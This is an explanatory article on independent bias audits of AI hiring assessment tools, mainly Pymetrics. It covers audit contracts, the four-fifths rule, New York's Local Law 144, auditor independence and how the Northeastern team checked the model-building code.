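# Independent audits of AI pre-employment assessment tools

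## What assessment tools do and what an audit examines

A pre-employment assessment tool is software that scores or sorts job applicants before an employer decides whom to interview or hire. Many employers buy these tools from the same few vendors. Often, no person looks at an application that receives a low score. Some vendors have responded to concerns about discrimination by hiring outside auditors. One auditor may read the source code and try to make the tool fail, while another may read little beyond the vendor's own documents.

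Pymetrics, a startup founded in 2013 and owned by the assessment vendor Harver since 2022, has been studied in unusual detail. Academics at Northeastern University audited its code in 2020, and a second academic team later analyzed four million real applications that its models had scored.

### From a game to a decision

Suppose a woman applies for a job as a financial analyst with an employer that uses Pymetrics. The employer sends her to the vendor's platform, where she plays 12 or 16 short games. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) traces the 12 core games to published psychological studies. Four of the paper's eight authors worked at Pymetrics, and the other four did the audit. The games have no winners or losers and are used to assess traits from how a person plays. These traits include appetite for risk, processing speed, trust, altruism and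 planning, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the study of the four million applications.

The software turns her play into features, which are numbers that each describe one aspect of it. A game about risk might yield the average size of her bets. The code that the Northeastern team audited used 64 features. A model built for this job combines the features into a score between 0 and 1. The score is roughly a measure of how much more her play resembles that of people who already do the job well at this employer than that of a comparison group from Pymetrics's database. The employer shapes the model mainly by choosing which employees serve as the examples.

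A threshold then turns scores into recommendations. Bommasani and colleagues counted a score above 0.5 as "recommend" and anything below as "do not recommend", which is how Pymetrics itself publishes results. But some employers see three tiers, typically cut at the 50th and 70th percentiles of scores, and some see five. The cutoff matters to an auditor because it changes the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants whom the tool recommends or passes. A model can therefore have similar selection rates across groups at one cutoff but very different rates at another.

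The employer then decides whom to interview, so "do not recommend" is formally only advice. Bommasani and colleagues treat it as a rejection because the average position in their data drew 2,404 applications and the models recommended against 41.8% of all applications. That is probably right at such volumes, but it is still an assumption because their data include scores and recommendations, not the employers' final decisions. They cite earlier work on smaller applicant pools in which people ranked in the bottom half still made the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time.

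If our applicant applies to another Pymetrics client within 330 days, the platform reuses her stored features. A model always gives the same features the same score, and 42 of the models screened applicants for more than one company. A rejection from one company therefore guarantees a rejection from any other that uses the same model.

*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the websites of 19 vendors and found that 12 offered questionnaires, six offered games and six offered video assessments. Questionnaire tools score an applicant's answers to set questions. Recorded-interview tools transcribe what the applicant says and analyze the words. Some vendors, including HireVue, have also analyzed faces, which Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* described as far beyond what AI could do. Application-matching tools compare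 a résumé or form with the job's requirements or with the records of past hires. Amazon built a résumé tool and shut it down after discovering that it was biased against women, but the public learned of this only years later, from a Reuters reporter.

Employers also use tools built on large language models, which can hold a conversational interview or search for, screen and rank candidates in one run. *Best Practices for AI and Workplace Assessment Technologies* (Gray and Rice, 2026), a guide to which experts from LinkedIn and Workday contributed, warns that identical inputs to such a model will not always yield the same output. An auditor who reruns a Pymetrics model on stored gameplay can expect the original score, but would learn much less from a single rerun of a language model.

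### Who sees what

Four parties have a stake in an audit, and none of them sees the whole process.

An applicant knows how she played the assessment game and whether the employer called. She can't tell from her own case whether the tool disadvantages people like her, because finding out requires many other applicants' results. Brookings observed that a plaintiff would often need broad access to an employer's hiring data to prove that an algorithm discriminated.

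The employer chooses the employees the vendor uses to train the model, supplies their performance records, receives the recommendations and later learns how well the people it hired perform. It may have asked applicants for their race and sex on its own form, and it decides whether Pymetrics may also ask. It does not ordinarily see the vendor's code or other employers' applicants.

The vendor holds the code, features and scores for all its clients. Its demographic records have large gaps. Pymetrics told the Northeastern auditors that over 75% of players complete its optional survey on gender and race, but only 40.2% of applicants had reported their race in the data that Bommasani and colleagues received. The vendor learns whom an employer hired and how well those people performed only if the employer shares that information.

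An auditor's access depends on the contract. Northeastern's team got source code, documentation and representative datasets, while HireVue's auditor got documentation for a single assessment. Raghavan and colleagues had no contract, so they worked from public websites and could report what vendors claimed but not how any particular model behaved. Tools built on a language model are harder to audit because the company that trained the model is a fifth party, and the vendor may know little about that company's choices of data and testing.

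### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law on job discrimination, covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin. Lawyers distinguish two ways of violating it. Disparate treatment means deliberately treating people differently because of one of these characteristics, as when a recruiter discards a résumé because the name suggests the applicant is Black. Under the theory of disparate impact, a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, regardless of intent.

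The standard example of the second is *Griggs v. Duke Power*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1971. Duke Power, a North Carolina utility, required a high school diploma and passing scores on two written tests for work outside its lowest-paying department. The requirements did not mention race. Trindel, Polli and Glazebrook (2020), the first two of them at Pymetrics, report that 58% of white test-takers passed, compared with 6% of Black test-takers, and that 34% of white men in the state had diplomas, compared with 12% of Black men.

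Vendors usually guard against disparate treatment by keeping race and sex out of the model's inputs, which an auditor with access to the code can check directly. To check for disparate impact, the auditor has to count outcomes by group, because a model with no demographic inputs can still rely on a feature, such as reaction time, whose values differ between groups.

An unequal effect does not by itself make a selection procedure illegal. Once a plaintiff shows that the procedure causes a disparate impact, the employer must prove that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Raghavan and colleagues explain that the plaintiff can still win by pointing to an alternative with less adverse impact that the employer could have adopted at little cost.

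Employers have long followed the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures when evaluating hiring tests. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, issued them with other federal agencies in 1978. The Guidelines describe how an employer can show that a test is valid, meaning that evidence supports using its scores to predict or judge job performance. They are also the source of the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that most audits of assessment tools are based on.

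To apply the rule, an auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. The result is the impact ratio. Suppose a tool recommends 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women:

- men's selection rate: 50 / 100 = 0.50
- women's selection rate: 30 / 100 = 0.30
- women's impact ratio: 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6

A ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny, so this tool fails. It would have needed to recommend 40 of the women to reach 0.8. By the same arithmetic, the Duke Power tests had a ratio of about 0.1. The rule flags possible problems but doesn't decide a case. Analysts usually pair it with a significance test because small groups can produce a low ratio by chance.

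The Guidelines may not last much longer. In an opinion of June 9, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rely on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. OPM, the federal personnel office, then removed references to them from its hiring regulations. The EEOC also plans to rescind its interpretive guidelines, with a final rule projected for November 2026 and taking effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review, but no report of a final rule had appeared by early December.

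None of this repeals the statute. The opinion lacks the force of law, and employers can still face disparate-impact claims, as the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Ogletree Deakins, another firm, argues that rescinding the Guidelines would remove employers' accepted method of defending a test but not their liability, and that courts might still apply the Guidelines' principles. Employers may also still have to collect race and sex data under some state laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*. The calculation in an audit is the same as before, but it is now less certain how much official weight a ratio of 0.8 carries.

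### Three kinds of audit

Researchers can test some systems without the company's knowledge, an approach that *Algorithm Audits*, the Northeastern team's page of audit materials, calls permissionless. This approach reveals little about assessment tools, because someone who sends employers invented applications learns who gets a call back but not how the software affected the decision. Most useful work therefore needs the vendor's consent, and it falls into three kinds.

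In a **cooperative audit**, a term introduced by Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern, a willing company gives outsiders private code and data so they can check whether the code does what the vendor says it does. Pymetrics claimed that every model it deployed passed the four-fifths rule, and the Northeastern team checked the process behind that claim. Their full report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, found that the code calculated impact ratios correctly and that training used no demographic data. The team also tried to get a biased model past the system's checks by feeding it corrupted datasets, but could not. They concluded that Pymetrics had passed, within stated limits. They did not examine whether the games measure anything relevant to a job, bias against groups outside the EEOC's categories of race, ethnicity and sex, or what happened after launch. The bias check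 they inspected uses data from past players who volunteered their demographics, and it runs before the model assesses any applicants.

In an **assurance audit**, the vendor runs the tests and the auditor gives an opinion on whether they meet set criteria, much as an accountant gives an opinion on a company's own books. The opinion's value depends on how demanding the criteria are and how much of the vendor's evidence the auditor verifies. Brookings found that algorithm auditing had no standards like those that bind financial auditors. Its example was HireVue, which hired the consultancy ORCAA. ORCAA read the documentation for one assessment and judged that it met the legal bar for nondiscrimination, without independently analyzing HireVue's data or evaluating its models. The review resembled an assurance audit because it relied on the vendor's own material, but there was no common standard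 to judge that material against. Brookings suggested that under a clear standard, the review might not count as an audit at all. HireVue still publicized it and misrepresented it in a press release.

An **outcome study** measures what happened to real applicants. Bommasani and colleagues obtained 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022, under an agreement that gave Pymetrics no power to edit or veto the research. Across all applications, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the 0.8 threshold. But about one in ten positions with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants, meaning a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant gap. This finding and Northeastern's pass can both be correct, because a model that reaches 0.8 on a panel of past players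 can still fall below it among the people who apply for a given job. Bommasani and colleagues did not measure whether the games predict performance, so they could not say whether the rejected applicants would have done the work well.

### New York's yearly audit

Until 2023, a vendor or employer that commissioned such an audit generally did so by choice. Local Law 144, which New York City passed in 2021 and began to enforce in July 2023, bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated hiring tool in the city unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool. The auditor must at least calculate selection rates, or scoring rates for tools that only output a score, and impact ratios by sex, by race or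 ethnicity, and by the two combined. The law sets no passing mark, so an employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool without violating this law. The duty falls on the employer, but the vendor holds most of the data, and the city's rules let several employers rely on one audit that combines their records. A vendor with many clients in New York therefore has good reason to commission a single audit for all of them every year.

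## Agreeing payment, access, scope and the right to publish

Before an auditor examines any code, the auditor and vendor have to agree on payment, access, scope and the right to publish. These terms limit what the audit can find, so anyone judging a finished audit should look for them first. Outsiders have examined Pymetrics's product under three quite different sets of terms.

Northeastern University and Pymetrics signed a research contract for the 2020 code audit, and the auditors posted it online. BABL AI, an Iowa firm that audits algorithms, set out its terms for the 2025 assurance audit in a letter to Harver at the front of its report. The report appears in full in Pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, a guide for employers. Bommasani and colleagues printed the data agreement for their 2026 outcome study as an appendix.

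| | Code audit, 2020 | Assurance audit, 2025 | Outcome study, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Pymetrics paid the university $104,465 | Harver paid BABL AI a fee | The agreement has no fee |
| Who picks the data | Pymetrics drew a sample of its models | Harver assembled a year of applicant data | Pymetrics supplied four years of applications |
| Who runs the tests | The auditors | Harver | The researchers |
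| What is off limits | The fairness rule, the choice of groups, and combinations of race and sex | All characteristics except race, ethnicity and sex | Any use outside the agreed research program |
| Who may publish | The auditors, after 30 days | Harver receives the report, and employers must post a summary | The researchers, after 30 days |

### Payment and the choice of data

Northeastern's project ran from March 26 to July 31, 2020. Pymetrics owed a third of the fee on signing, a third on April 30 and a third within 30 days of the end date, while the auditors had 60 days from the end date to deliver their final report. Wilson and colleagues report that all the money arrived before they delivered their findings, so Pymetrics could not hold back payment over a bad result. But the contract did not guarantee that order. It also provided for a meeting about the main findings once the research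 was over, and a less scrupulous sponsor could have attended that meeting with a third of the fee still unpaid. (The summary of the auditors' report describes the payments as "up-front", which matches neither the contract nor a later passage of the same report.)

BABL AI's letter states that "the payment of fees is unrelated to the decision rendered". That covers the current audit's fee but not the prospect of a fee for the next one. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023), from two years earlier, contains the same sentence about the same product, and Pymetrics describes the audit as annual.

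The vendor helped choose the evidence all three times. In 2020, Pymetrics gave the auditors eight notebooks, documents containing the code for building a model. One was a blank template. Pymetrics drew five at random from its previous six months of client work, and another came from a client that had asked for extensive changes to the bias test. The last came with the data behind its model, and the auditors spent most of their time on it. They acknowledge that they assumed good faith. As a partial check, they watched a Pymetrics data scientist build and launch a model, and the process matched the code they had read. It would have been better for the auditors to draw the sample themselves from a full list of models, with the clients' names removed if necessary.

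Bommasani and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by getting the whole record instead of a sample. They decided which entries to drop, such as test models and duplicate applications, though they discussed those choices with Pymetrics's data scientists. They still had to trust that the record was complete.

In June 2025, Harver ran the bias tests itself on applicants from 2024. BABL AI read Harver's documents, interviewed its staff, watched some of the analysis and inspected samples of the data. BABL AI's *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools*, a case study on the British government's website, says that this approach costs less and takes less time than having auditors do the testing, and that it reduces the auditors' liability. The firm also concedes that companies can "lie, hide problems, or modify testing results" without its auditors noticing. Recalculating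 every figure from the raw records would catch altered results, but it would not reveal whether the records themselves had been altered.

### What the auditors agreed not to question

The work plan attached to Northeastern's contract defined fairness to mean that every model ready for use met the four-fifths rule for race and gender groups, and that Pymetrics withheld any model that could not. The auditors agreed not to challenge the four-fifths rule, how Pymetrics measured it, the list of groups or the decision to test for bias after training a model. They also agreed not to test combinations such as Black women or Asian men.

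Wilson and colleagues explain that Pymetrics was interested in testing combinations of demographic groups, but that regulators did not recognize them. Someone might sue if the company passed over a more accurate model to meet a standard the law did not impose. That risk is a reason not to make combinations a condition of passing the audit, but a weak reason not to measure them, since an auditor can report a ratio without anyone choosing a model because of it. New York's law, passed the following year, requires this calculation.

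Within those limits, the contract let Wilson alone decide how to do the work. The team looked into matters that the work plan's definition of fairness did not mention, such as how Pymetrics filled in missing game data and whether a careless employee could release a biased model. They did not tell Pymetrics which tests they planned, and they asked deliberately vague questions when they needed technical help. Their tests were only partly secret, however, because the plan that Pymetrics had signed already described one kind of attack, training a model on a sample made up entirely, or 90%, of white men. The auditors also did all their analysis on a virtual machine that Pymetrics had set up for them.

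The 2026 agreement had a much looser scope. Its research plan centered on whether Pymetrics's models tend to rate the same people low everywhere, and added "various group-level analyses" without listing them. That phrase left room for the study's job-by-job findings on race, which a narrower list of permitted questions might well have excluded.

BABL AI audited the tool against criteria it had written and published for New York's law. It states in its report that it makes no finding that the model is free of bias, or even that the law applies to the tool. An impact ratio below 0.8 for a group would not automatically have led to a fail, because the criteria require only that the vendor justify such a result by explaining its likely sources. BABL AI also checked whether Harver had someone accountable for bias and had carried out a risk assessment. These checks are reasonable, but an employer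 that sees only the word "pass" could easily misunderstand what it covers.

### Who may publish, and when

Northeastern had to show Pymetrics any proposed publication 30 days before submitting it. Pymetrics could ask the university to remove proprietary information, and could delay publication by up to another 30 days to file a patent, but could not otherwise edit or block the results. If the findings were negative, Pymetrics could start fixing the problems at once and have the publication describe the fixes. Security researchers commonly give companies a similar period to repair a flaw before disclosing it. The practice makes sense here too, provided the publication also describes the original problems.

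Even when a company may remove only secrets from an audit report, it can remove something important. At Pymetrics's request, the auditors blacked out the section of their report on how the company trains its models. The paper they later wrote with Pymetrics staff included a less detailed version of that section.

The contract also allowed Pymetrics to use Northeastern's name and logo in an initial press release, which it could share through its marketing channels, but it needed written approval to use them in any other publicity. It could give clients the final report only complete and unedited, a condition that stops a vendor from circulating the verdict without the list of exclusions. Under the 2026 agreement, neither side could use the other's name in publicity without written consent.

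The publication clause in that agreement supports Bommasani and colleagues' statement that Pymetrics had no veto. It lets the company remove confidential information and, as in 2020, have its fixes documented. Another clause gave Pymetrics more leverage by letting either side end the agreement on 30 days' notice. The researchers would then have had to stop using the data and could have published only the work they had already finished. Northeastern's contract required 90 days' notice, so from early May 2020 Pymetrics could no longer have ended the project before its planned finish.

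Both agreements also required the researchers to delete the data within 24 hours of the end date. For Northeastern, that deadline could fall two months before the final report was due. For the 2026 study, access ran until December 31, 2025, and the paper was received on January 13, 2026. Unless Pymetrics extended the term, the team could not have rerun an analysis that a reviewer questioned.

BABL AI's report shows no comparable right for the auditor to publish. The firm gives the client a verdict of "pass", "minor remediations" or "fail". The 2025 report describes the auditor writing up and certifying the algorithm if the company passes, but not what the public would learn if it fails. A reader who finds only passes in public therefore can't tell how many companies failed, or fixed a problem and tried again.

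### Should the vendor pay?

Wilson and colleagues expected that taking Pymetrics's money would raise doubts about their objectivity. They considered working for free but decided against it. They argue that if people trusted only unpaid audits, many academics and journalists could not afford to do them, and much of the work would fall on graduate students, who would be doing skilled labor for a company without pay. After consulting other academics, the team took the money as a grant to the university instead of as personal fees, which added some institutional oversight.

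This is a good argument for paying auditors but a weaker one for having the vendor pay them. The auditors seem to recognize this, since they say the problem arises when no government or foundation will provide the money.

Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) make the sharpest criticism in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*. FAccT, the academic conference on fairness in computing, published the joint paper in 2021. They object that Pymetrics funded the work and set its scope, and that half of the paper's authors were Pymetrics employees. The company's chief executive was listed last, a position computer scientists often reserve for the senior or supervising author. Wilson also sat on the conference's executive committee when the conference accepted the paper. The authors disclosed the funding and the limits they had accepted, but the critics do not consider disclosure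 sufficient. They doubt that anyone would have submitted the paper if its results had gone against Pymetrics.

Young and colleagues support their case with evidence from medicine, where reviews have repeatedly found that company-funded research tends to favor the sponsor. The methods in such studies can be rigorous, but bias comes from which results are published and how researchers interpret them. If something similar happened with Pymetrics, it would have affected the choice of questions more than the calculations. The 2020 team did not examine outcomes for real applicants after launch, where the 2026 study later found adverse impact. This does not show that payment influenced the scope, because any first audit has to leave a lot out.

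The criticism applies more strongly to the joint paper than to the audit. The audit team wrote the original report alone and had the right to publish it whatever it found. The joint paper came afterward, by mutual agreement, and a bad result would probably have prevented the paper but not the report. The claim that Pymetrics defined the scope is correct for the fairness standard but overstated for the tests. The critics also write that Pymetrics used the paper's acceptance in its marketing, but the blog post they cite for the "independently audited" claim is dated May 13, 2020, before the audit had finished.

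Inviting the vendor's staff to be co-authors still seems like a mistake. According to a note in the joint paper, they contributed to the background, design and discussion but did not write or alter the audit's methods or results. Readers have to take that on trust, and the paper mixes the company's account of its product with the auditors' verdict on it. Pymetrics could have published its own description and a response to the audit under its own name.

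### What happens when the audited party pays

The best field evidence comes from pollution control. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year randomized trial with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to hire and pay a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator.

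The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Half of them, chosen at random, stayed under the old system. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate that covered the cost of measurement and a modest profit.
- They sent an independent agency, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
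- In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements.

The researchers had the same agencies repeat some readings at plants under the old system too, and found that 29% of audits there falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to make such a false report, a drop of 23 percentage points. The improvement held when the researchers compared the same auditors working under both systems, so it did not come from hiring more honest people. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

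Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average. For most plants, this was less than the estimated cost of doing the work properly, so some auditors had presumably not taken all the readings they reported.

Evidence from finance points the same way. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia's comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

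As in Gujarat, the vendor of a hiring tool chooses and pays its auditor and can go elsewhere next year. But the vendor has less to gain from a false ratio, because New York's law has no passing mark, whereas a Gujarat plant that broke the limit risked a fine or closure. A low ratio could still put off clients or help a plaintiff. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other sectors. They also tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say from the experiment how much each one contributed, although other evidence from the second year suggests that tying pay to accuracy helped. The trial is not evidence that BABL AI or Northeastern reported anything false.

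One lesson that probably does carry over is the value of repeating some of the work. In Gujarat, this meant sending people back to a factory. For a hiring tool, a second analyst could recalculate a sample of the ratios from stored records, at much lower cost.

### New York's test of independence

New York City's rules for Local Law 144 define an independent auditor as someone capable of objective and impartial judgment on everything within the audit's scope. The auditor cannot have been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool. During the audit, the auditor also cannot have an employment relationship with the vendor or with an employer that wants to use the tool, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either.

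This test would rule out a vendor auditing itself and an auditor who owns shares in the vendor. It still lets the vendor choose and pay the auditor, and auditors do not treat their fee as a financial interest. The limits on employment and financial ties apply only during the audit, so an auditor could take a job with the vendor a week after it ends. The test also does not cover an auditor's hope of being rehired the next year. The Northeastern team would very likely have passed, despite the joint paper.

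Advice given before the audit is harder to classify. BABL AI asks prospective clients about their testing and, if they are not ready, gives them guidance on preparing. There is nothing wrong with an auditor explaining what evidence to bring, but an auditor who helps design the bias test and then gives an opinion on it is reviewing their own work. It is unclear whether the rules would treat that help as developing the tool.

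BABL AI voluntarily follows stricter definitions of auditor independence than the city requires. One comes from ForHumanity, a nonprofit that writes standards for AI audits, and the other from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 US law that tightened the auditing of public companies. Other auditors can choose not to follow these definitions.

Gujarat's old system had stricter rules on paper than New York has now. Audit teams needed set qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. More than a quarter of the audits still contained false passes. New York does not license bias auditors, limit repeat engagements or routinely recalculate the auditors' figures.

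### Terms worth insisting on

An employer can ask for these terms before it buys a tool, and an auditor can ask for them before signing.

- The client should pay the whole fee before the auditor discusses any findings, or place it with a third party at the start. Otherwise an unpaid installment gives the client leverage just as bad news arrives.
- Someone other than the vendor should choose the auditor where possible, for example a group of employers that pool the cost. If the vendor must choose, a fixed term of several years without renewal removes the incentive to please it for the sake of the next contract.
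- The auditor should draw the sample from a complete list of models and jobs, because a vendor that picks the sample can leave out its worst cases.
- The auditor should recalculate the results from raw records, and a second analyst should repeat a random share of them. Reading the vendor's own calculations can't reveal a number that someone changed before the auditor saw it.
- The contract may fix the standard for passing, but it should let the auditor measure and report other things. Northeastern's agreement on combinations of race and sex kept a useful number out of the report for no good reason.
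- The auditor should be free to publish any result, including a failure. The vendor can have 30 days to identify trade secrets and start repairs, but the report should describe the original problem as well as the repair.
- Once the auditor has the data, the vendor should not be able to withdraw it except for a serious breach such as a leak. The auditor should also keep a secure copy for perhaps a year after publication, to answer challenges.
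- The vendor should share the report only in full, so that clients see what the auditor did not examine.
- The auditor should not take a job with the vendor, sell it advice or write papers with its staff for a year or two afterward. Wilson signed a promise not to work for Pymetrics's competitors, which protected the company's secrets but did nothing for the audit's independence.
- Both sides should publish the contract. Most of the weaknesses in Northeastern's terms are visible only because the auditors posted theirs.

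## Inspecting how models are built

Frida Polli, Pymetrics's chief executive, told Fortune in 2019 that the company was close to hiring an outside expert to audit its system and planned to have public results by summer 2020. Christo Wilson and three Northeastern colleagues audited the system that summer. Brookings later compared their audit with HireVue's and judged it substantially deeper and more open. The audit is still worth copying, partly because the auditors recorded what they tried and partly because its gaps are easy to find.

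### How Pymetrics builds a model

To build a model, a Pymetrics analyst first asks the employer what the job involves and how it measures performance. The employer then has successful employees in that job, usually 50 to 100, play the twelve core games. In their joint paper with Pymetrics staff, Wilson and colleagues call these employees the in group.

A Pymetrics data scientist draws two more sets of people from the company's database of past players, which held over two million at the time. The out group is a comparison group meant to resemble likely applicants. The bias group, which Pymetrics uses to test a model before launch, consists of players who volunteered their race and sex. It typically has over 10,000 members, in equal proportions from each of the EEOC's groups.

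The software then cleans the data. It corrects for differences between playing on a phone and on a computer, and by default it drops anyone who missed more than two games. It moves impossible or extreme values to the nearest allowed value and fills any remaining gaps. Finally, it puts all 64 features on a common scale, so a feature measured in thousands doesn't outweigh one measured in fractions.

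The model is a support vector machine, a standard method that treats each player as a point in space, with one dimension for each feature, and finds the boundary that best separates the in group from the out group. The auditors thought this was a reasonable choice for a small number of features and examples. But nobody knows how well the people in the out group would do the job, and some of them might be excellent. The model therefore learns how this employer's good employees differ from players in general, not how they differ from bad employees.

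Pymetrics searches for a subset of its 64 features that predicts well and passes the four-fifths rule. There are about 18 billion billion possible subsets, too many to try, so the code uses a beam search, which tries small changes to a set of features, keeps a few of the best results and builds on those. At each step, the code trains a model, runs it on the bias group and calculates the lowest impact ratio. For example, dropping one feature might make the model slightly less accurate but raise women's impact ratio from 0.76 to 0.84, above the rule's threshold of 0.8, so the search could keep the smaller set.

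Many different models predict about equally well. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) gives the example of two equally accurate models, one that selects more people from one group and one that selects both groups at similar rates. A developer can often choose a model like the second without losing accuracy, which also makes it harder for a plaintiff to point to a fairer alternative.

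People make decisions throughout this process. Before training, the data scientist sees which features correlate with race or sex and can remove any by hand. After the search, the data scientist sees the best models that meet minimum standards for both accuracy and fairness, and can adjust the top one. The search measures impact ratios with the cutoff at the 70th percentile of scores, but the final model has to pass at both the 50th and the 70th. If no model passes, the analyst goes back to the employer to redefine the job, choose different employees or find a better measure of performance.

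### Does the code match the documents?

Pymetrics gives prospective clients who sign a nondisclosure agreement documents that describe its bias test. The auditors read the code by hand to check whether it matched those documents. Wilson and colleagues found no errors in the impact ratio calculation or in the search that relies on it. The code covered all seven groups that Pymetrics had promised to test: men, women, and White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and multiracial people. The code also showed the results to the data scientist several times during the build.

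Pymetrics had already published a version of its bias test as free software, *audit-AI*, so anyone could read the formula. But only someone with access to the company's private code could tell whether Pymetrics applied the test to the models it sold.

An impact ratio is a single division, so the company was unlikely to get it wrong. Errors are more likely in what goes into the division, such as who is in the panel, where the cutoff falls and how the code handles missing values. An auditor with limited time should spend most of it checking these.

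### Race and sex in training

The in group and out group contained no demographic data or obvious stand-ins for it, such as zip codes. Only the bias group had demographic labels, and the code used that group only to evaluate features and models. Two applicants with identical gameplay would therefore get the same score whatever their race or sex.

Demographic data still influences the finished model. The search discards feature sets that give poor ratios on the bias group, so the race and sex of past players help decide which features are kept. This is how the method reduces adverse impact, and it is consistent with the auditors' finding. But an audit report should say "the model takes no demographic inputs" rather than "the model is blind to race and sex", because the first is more accurate.

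The auditors' data also show why leaving out race and sex isn't enough. They compared men's and women's values on each of the 64 features and found significant differences in 19 with one statistical test and 30 with another. Across pairs of racial and ethnic groups, 17.5% of the comparisons showed significant differences on the first test and 33.4% on the second.

### Trying to get a biased model through

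For this test, the auditors imagined a dishonest employer that could submit any in-group. It might submit only white men so that the model would reproduce its current workforce. Or it might have one employee play the games 50 times and invent performance records for 50 people.

The auditors ran manipulated datasets through the code. Some in-groups were too small or had very unbalanced gameplay, which made the search fail in a way that a data scientist would presumably notice. Others were manipulated more subtly, with too many players from one demographic group, such as white men. For these, the code either found no model that passed the four-fifths rule or found one that did, and the auditors counted both outcomes as failed attacks.

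The result owes a lot to the good design decision to test every candidate model in the search on a bias group from Pymetrics's own database. An employer can tamper with the in group but not with the bias group. Anyone inspecting a similar system should check that the client can't influence the test data.

However, the attack counted as a success only if the code failed to flag a biased model. A model trained on white men could pass on the bias group and still favor white men among the employer's actual applicants. A model that had learned the habits of one man who played 50 times could also pass, by recommending men and women at equal rates, and still be useless for choosing financial analysts.

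The auditors call their hypothetical employer unrealistically powerful, because it would have to coach people or write software to play in particular ways, and also deceive the Pymetrics analyst. They did not try attacks from inside the company. An insider could do more damage, for example by altering the bias group or the cutoff.

### Human error and the checklist

The finding that every route through the code leads to the bias test holds only when the code is run as intended. A data scientist could train a model, skip the test and upload the result. The servers that hosted finished models did not repeat the test, because Pymetrics assumed its data scientists were trustworthy.

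Pymetrics relied on manual review instead. The data scientist who built a model had to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions, covering where the data came from, which game data the model used, whether the search met the minimum standards and what share of each group passed. They had to copy the important numbers into the checklist and explain in writing any significant departure from the standard process. A second data scientist then reviewed the checklist and the code before release, so it would have taken two people working together to release a biased model on purpose. Pymetrics could have automated much of this but wanted its staff to recheck their work.

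Wilson and colleagues concluded that the review gave reasonable assurance against both negligence and bad intentions. That seems fair as a judgment of the review's design, but they give little evidence of how well it worked. They don't report how often a reviewer sent a model back, and they didn't plant a faulty model to see whether the second reviewer would catch it. Pymetrics had more than 600 active client engagements between January and October 2020, and people who fill in a long checklist that often may start to do it by habit.

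An automatic bias test at upload would be a useful addition. The auditors thought it would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to force data scientists to run the test while building a model without taking away their freedom to adapt it. With a test at upload, they could build a model however they liked, but the server would accept it only after recalculating the ratios on a stored panel. Clients who had asked for a different fairness standard would need an exception, which the second reviewer could approve.

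### The missing-data experiment

The audit's longest experiment was about missing data. Data could be missing because a player skipped a game, gave up halfway or lost their internet connection. In the one complete dataset the auditors had, 2,666 of the 10,786 players in the bias group lacked at least one feature. Black players tended to lack more features than players in any other group, and the differences were too large to be due to chance.

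Pymetrics filled in each missing value with the median, the middle value for that feature among all players. Suppose the median for some feature is 50 overall but 40 among Black players. A Black player with a missing value gets a 50, which makes them look more like everyone else than they probably are. If many players have missing values, the bias test relies partly on these invented numbers and could miss a real difference between groups.

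Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) showed that changing how someone evaluates a single model can change a fairness measure greatly, enough to let a developer manipulate the result. The auditors therefore tested whether median filling could have produced a false pass.

They started by measuring how well different methods fill gaps:

1. They removed everyone with a gap, which left 8,120 players whose values they knew.
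2. They deleted values at random from each feature, starting with 10% of them and going up to 50%.
3. They filled the holes using seven methods. One was the median. The other six estimate a missing value from a player's other features: a decision tree, a group of randomized trees called extra trees, a type of regression, and three versions of nearest neighbors, which looks for the most similar players.
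4. They compared the filled data with the original, both overall and within each demographic group, and counted the features that now differed significantly.

The decision tree came closest to the original data, and the median was the worst of the seven.

The auditors deleted values at random for this comparison, but in real data the missing values cluster. In the two games they plot, about 80% of players had complete data, and most of the others were missing all or most of that game's features. A decision tree can probably estimate one missing value quite well from the rest of the same game, but it has less data to use when the whole game is missing. Its advantage over the median may therefore be smaller in practice.

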